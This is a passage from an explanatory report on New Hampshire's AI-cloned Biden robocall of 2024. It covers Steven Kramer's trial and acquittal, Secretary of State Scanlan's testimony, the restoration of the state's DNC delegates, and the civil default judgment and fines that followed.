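The Vermont Secretary of State advises people, in *A.I. Deepfakes & Scams*, to listen for slurred words, a flat tone and background noise. These clues may catch a bad fake, but a recording without them isn't necessarily real, and a real call on a poor line can have all three. The clues will probably also disappear as the software improves. Jeremiah Johnson, an AI researcher at the University of New Hampshire, told Watkins in *Artificial intelligence in elections generates apprehension and acceptance* that this had already happened with images, where newer models no longer make the mistakes with hands and teeth that used to give fakes away. Scanlan's advice to contact an election official avoids this problem if voters look up the number themselves instead of calling back the one on the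 screen.

People in New Hampshire already worry about AI's effect on elections. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Poll* (2026), 55% of respondents expected it to be "very negative" over the next decade, and another 19% expected it to be "somewhat negative". But general suspicion can also cause problems. Rijul Gupta, who runs the detection company Deep Media, told the senators that once anything could be fake, a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Voters who learn only to distrust what they hear might believe the politician. They also need somewhere to confirm what is true, which is the stronger part of Scanlan's advice.

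### Useful AI

Scanlan thought AI could also help voters. He told Watkins that they could use it like a search engine to get a "very quick and accurate response" about how elections work. This was optimistic, because AI systems can give wrong answers that sound confident, and election rules vary from state to state. A voter would still need to check a deadline or an identification rule with the officials whom Scanlan calls the trusted source.

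In the October interview, Scanlan described videos that Arizona's secretary of state had shown him. In them, the secretary seemed to speak about elections in four or five foreign languages, in his own voice, although he did not speak all of them. Scanlan saw that such videos could help officials reach voters who are hard to reach in English.

House Bill 1596 makes no exception for a person who agrees to be imitated. If a New Hampshire election official released a video like this within 90 days of an election, it would probably count as a deepfake, because it would show the official saying words he or she never spoke. The office would then have to add the standard disclosure that the video showed speech that "did not occur," even if the translation was accurate.

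## Scanlan's testimony at the trial of Steven Kramer, and the outcome

New Hampshire charged Kramer five weeks after Scanlan asked senators for quick prosecution of people who try to suppress votes. Attorney General Formella announced the indictment on May 23, 2024, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that prosecutors brought charges in several counties and that the cases were combined into one trial. The trial opened in Belknap County Superior Court on June 5, 2025, and Scanlan testified the following Tuesday.

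### The charges and Kramer's answers to them

Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. The felony counts alleged that he had attempted, on deceptive grounds, to prevent or deter someone from voting, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had stayed home. Scanlan had told the Senate that nobody could know whether anyone had.

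Kramer admitted arranging the call but said he did it to warn the country about AI. He told the jury on June 11 that people using AI in campaigns were calling him often, that the lack of regulation worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to act. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he had no regrets and thought he had probably spurred AI rules in several states.

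The prosecution answered that Kramer had behaved like someone with something to hide. Ramer (2025), in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*, describes the opening statement of assistant attorney general Brendan O'Donnell, who told jurors that Kramer had used his father's online bank account to pay the magician and had invented a client's name in an email to one of the companies involved. Kramer did not contact the authorities until the magician had named him in public and investigators were already tracing the calls to him.

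Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number Kramer had spoofed, also testified on June 11. She said that Kramer called her months after the primary and said he chose her number because he knew she would alert the police and the press. She did not believe him. Kramer had given federal investigators more practical reasons for using her number. All of these reasons could be true, but the one he gave Sullivan fits much better with the call being meant as a public warning.

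Kramer also argued that there was no election for him to suppress, because the DNC had not sanctioned the primary and it was therefore a straw poll, an unofficial vote that decides nothing. His lawyer, Thomas Reid, called the robocall "opinion and commentary" on the DNC's decision to block the state's delegates, and said the real attack on the primary had come from the DNC. The prosecution replied that New Hampshire had held a lawful election under its own statute, regardless of the DNC's position.

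The two defenses can be consistent, since someone who wanted to demonstrate the danger of voice cloning might choose a vote he thought was meaningless to limit the harm. Reid's phrase "opinion and commentary" is harder to reconcile with this, because protesting against the DNC is a different purpose from warning about AI, and the recording mentioned neither.

The DNC's position also explains only part of the message. In their January 5 letter, Moore and Roosevelt (2024) asked the state party and the candidates to take every possible step not to participate. A caller who agreed with them could have told Democrats that no delegates were at stake. Nothing in the letter supported the suggestion that voters had to "save" their vote for November, or required the use of Biden's voice or Sullivan's phone number.

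Reid also made a narrower argument, that the message never told anyone not to vote. This is true only in that no sentence gives that order outright. The first half dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted him. One of them, Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?"

On the impersonation counts, Reid said that the recording did not include Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The missing name is a weak argument, since the recording relied on listeners recognizing Biden's voice. His status was a more serious problem for the state, because he had chosen to stay off the ballot.

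### What the judge allowed jurors to consider

Before the trial, prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to exclude the argument that the primary was a meaningless straw poll. They said evidence about the DNC was irrelevant and could confuse the jury. Leonard refused in March 2025, ruling that what the DNC had done, and how Kramer understood it, bore on why he sent the calls and what he meant them to do.

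This made Kramer's beliefs relevant even if they were mistaken. The voter suppression law requires that a defendant knowingly tried to keep someone from voting in an election. A juror who thought Kramer sincerely saw the primary as a party dispute with no legal force might doubt that he had done so.

Leonard also granted the prosecution's request to accept as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as the law defines it, on January 23, 2024. Jurors would hear this conclusion but would not have to accept it. Criminal courts commonly leave jurors that freedom because the prosecution has to prove its case to them, not just to the judge.

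Jurors could in principle consider the DNC's view as evidence of Kramer's state of mind while accepting that the election was lawful. But Reid combined the two issues, telling jurors that Kramer "didn't see it as a real election, because it wasn't." They were free to accept both claims.

### Scanlan on the witness stand

The defense called Scanlan on June 10. Litterst reported in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial*, for the New Hampshire television station WMUR, that Kramer's lawyers asked him about the DNC's response to the primary. Scanlan said the primary was "designed to elect delegates to go to the national convention." He said that whether the national party accepted New Hampshire's delegates "is on them."

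Litterst's short report does not describe any cross-examination, and it wrongly says the calls went out on primary day. The Associated Press stories on Kramer's testimony and on the verdict do not mention Scanlan. The two sentences Litterst quotes are therefore weak evidence of how Scanlan's testimony was received in court.

The defense called Scanlan, who oversaw the election Kramer was accused of attacking. Reid wanted jurors to be angry at the DNC, and Scanlan had publicly criticized the national party and Biden before the robocall. As secretary of state, he could also confirm that the party had refused to recognize the result.

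Scanlan answered by distinguishing the state's job from the party's. Under state law, New Hampshire sets the date, prints the ballots, counts the votes and declares a winner. The party then decides whether to use the result to choose delegates. If it refuses, as the DNC did, the election has still taken place.

The prosecution could use this distinction to argue that the people Kramer called had a legal right to vote on January 23, and that the voter suppression law protected that right whether or not the party awarded delegates. By saying the decision was "on them," Scanlan held the party responsible for what happened to the delegates without conceding that anything was wrong with the election.

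Scanlan's description of the primary's purpose was more useful to the defense. If the primary exists to elect delegates, and everyone knew in January 2024 that this one would elect none, jurors could conclude that it had not served its only purpose. Formella had taken a firmer position in his order to the DNC before the primary, arguing that the election had meaning with or without delegates. Scanlan's quoted testimony does not contradict Formella, but it gave Reid an official statement of a purpose that the January vote could not fulfill.

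Neither use of Scanlan's testimony establishes what Kramer intended. Scanlan could explain how the primary worked, but he had no special knowledge of why Kramer sent the calls.

Scanlan's testimony also confirms the limit of the assurance that, by his office's account, he gave voters in January 2024. Their votes would count in the state's tally, but he said under oath that the decision on delegates was up to the party. A Democrat who heard only that votes would "count" could easily have missed that limit.

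### How New Hampshire got its delegates back

By the time of the trial, the DNC had dropped its threat to exclude the state's delegates. On April 30, 2024, two weeks after Scanlan's Senate testimony, its rules committee voted to seat the full delegation. *Democrats restore New Hampshire’s convention delegates after party-run nominating event* (Cohen, 2024) reports 25 pledged delegates and nine automatic ones, who attend because of the positions they hold.

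The committee based this decision on a separate event that the state party had held the previous Saturday at Saint Anselm College, not on the January vote. The party's new delegate plan called the event a "party-run delegate selection primary." Several members of the party's state committee said they had not known it was a primary or a nominating event, according to NHPR's *DNC restores NH's delegates after a nominating event unknown to many Democrats* (2024). The party did not release the results. Sullivan, who did not attend, said that a few Democrats had cast ballots listing only Biden, and she called the claim that this met the DNC's rules "ridiculous."

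Under this compromise, New Hampshire kept its early primary and its convention seats, while the DNC never recognized the January result. Dean Phillips and Marianne Williamson could not win delegates at the April event because they had broken party rules by campaigning in the January primary. Phillips had won almost 20% of the January vote, normally enough for some delegates under the party's 15% threshold. Those votes counted in the state's totals but did not affect the delegation.

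The seating of the delegates therefore gave the prosecution limited help. It showed that the DNC had been willing to back down, but not that the January ballots had chosen anyone. It also came three months after the robocall, so it could not have affected what Kramer believed when he sent the call.

### The acquittal

On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. The Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) said that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense's arguments about the straw poll and Biden's candidacy. This is a reasonable guess, but juries do not give reasons for a not guilty verdict.

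The jurors could have acquitted Kramer even if they accepted that the primary was a real election. They might, for example, have doubted that he intended to keep people from voting and decided separately that Biden was not a candidate. The acquittal establishes only that the state failed to prove its charges beyond a reasonable doubt, not that the primary was a straw poll or that the message was true. It also does not bind another court that hears a similar case.

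The verdict fits poorly with how Scanlan had described the call. In his written Senate testimony, five weeks before the indictment, he referred to "the crime" as an attempt at voter suppression. He and the other officials had also told voters that the message was illegal. That warning was defensible as advice before an election, since officials had to respond within a day and voters needed to know that the message was false, but it claimed more about criminal guilt than the state could later prove.

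Scanlan had told Senator Whitehouse that it would probably take this case "to figure out where the gaps are" in the criminal law, according to the hearing record published by the U.S. Senate. The trial only partly settled that question, by showing that a defense lawyer would look for gaps in the status of a primary that a party disowns and of a candidate who is not on the ballot. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say which of these mattered, or whether the problem was the law or the evidence of Kramer's intent.

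Neither of those possible gaps has much to do with AI. Reid could have made the same arguments for a client who had hired a human impressionist, which supports Scanlan's view that AI was only a tool in this case. A law aimed at deepfakes would not necessarily close those gaps, and New Hampshire's House Bill 1596 is also unclear about write-in candidates.

It is unclear whether Scanlan reported back to Whitehouse, as he had offered. After the verdict, NHPR and the Associated Press quoted Formella, who said his office remained committed to enforcing the election laws.

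### The fine and the voters' lawsuit

The acquittal did not cancel the $6 million fine that the FCC had imposed on Kramer under federal law for the false caller ID. He told the Associated Press during the trial that he would not pay it, and he was still refusing in November 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The carrier, Lingo Telecom, settled with the FCC for $1 million in August 2024.

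The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters had sued Kramer and three companies in March 2024. Lingo left the case by agreement a year later. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting accepted a court order in which they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League. Kramer never responded to the suit.

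A federal magistrate judge recommended a default judgment against Kramer, which is a ruling against someone who fails to answer a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not protect him because the suit relied on different statutes and the voters had to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. The magistrate judge found Kramer liable under both the Voting Rights Act and a federal law on robocalls, as well as New Hampshire's rules on sponsor identification and caller ID.

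The state-law claims depended on whether the recording named its sponsor. They therefore avoided the arguments that had caused trouble at the criminal trial, which concerned whether the DNC recognized the primary and whether Kramer wanted people to stay home.

Each of the three voters was entitled to $2,500, which the magistrate judge recommended tripling to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three had realized that the call was not from Biden, and all had voted. The Center Square reported that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendations, and Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) dates his order to November 21, 2025. He also barred Kramer from running similar robocall schemes nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, pointing to his acquittal, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would consider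 further action.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than the League suggested when it called it a "critical precedent" against using AI as a weapon in elections. By not responding, Kramer conceded the plaintiffs' factual claims, so no court tested his account of his motives against theirs. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which courts disagree. An earlier ruling in the case may be more useful to future plaintiffs. In March 2025 the court refused a request by two of the companies to dismiss the suit, holding that the robocall, as the plaintiffs described it, could be an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

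In November 2026, Scanlan asked lawmakers to keep him in office, describing himself as "a proven leader" who ran the office in a nonpartisan way (Rogers, 2026, *Secretary Scanlan seeks reelection amid new Democrat majority*). They replaced him with Carleigh Beriont on December 2.
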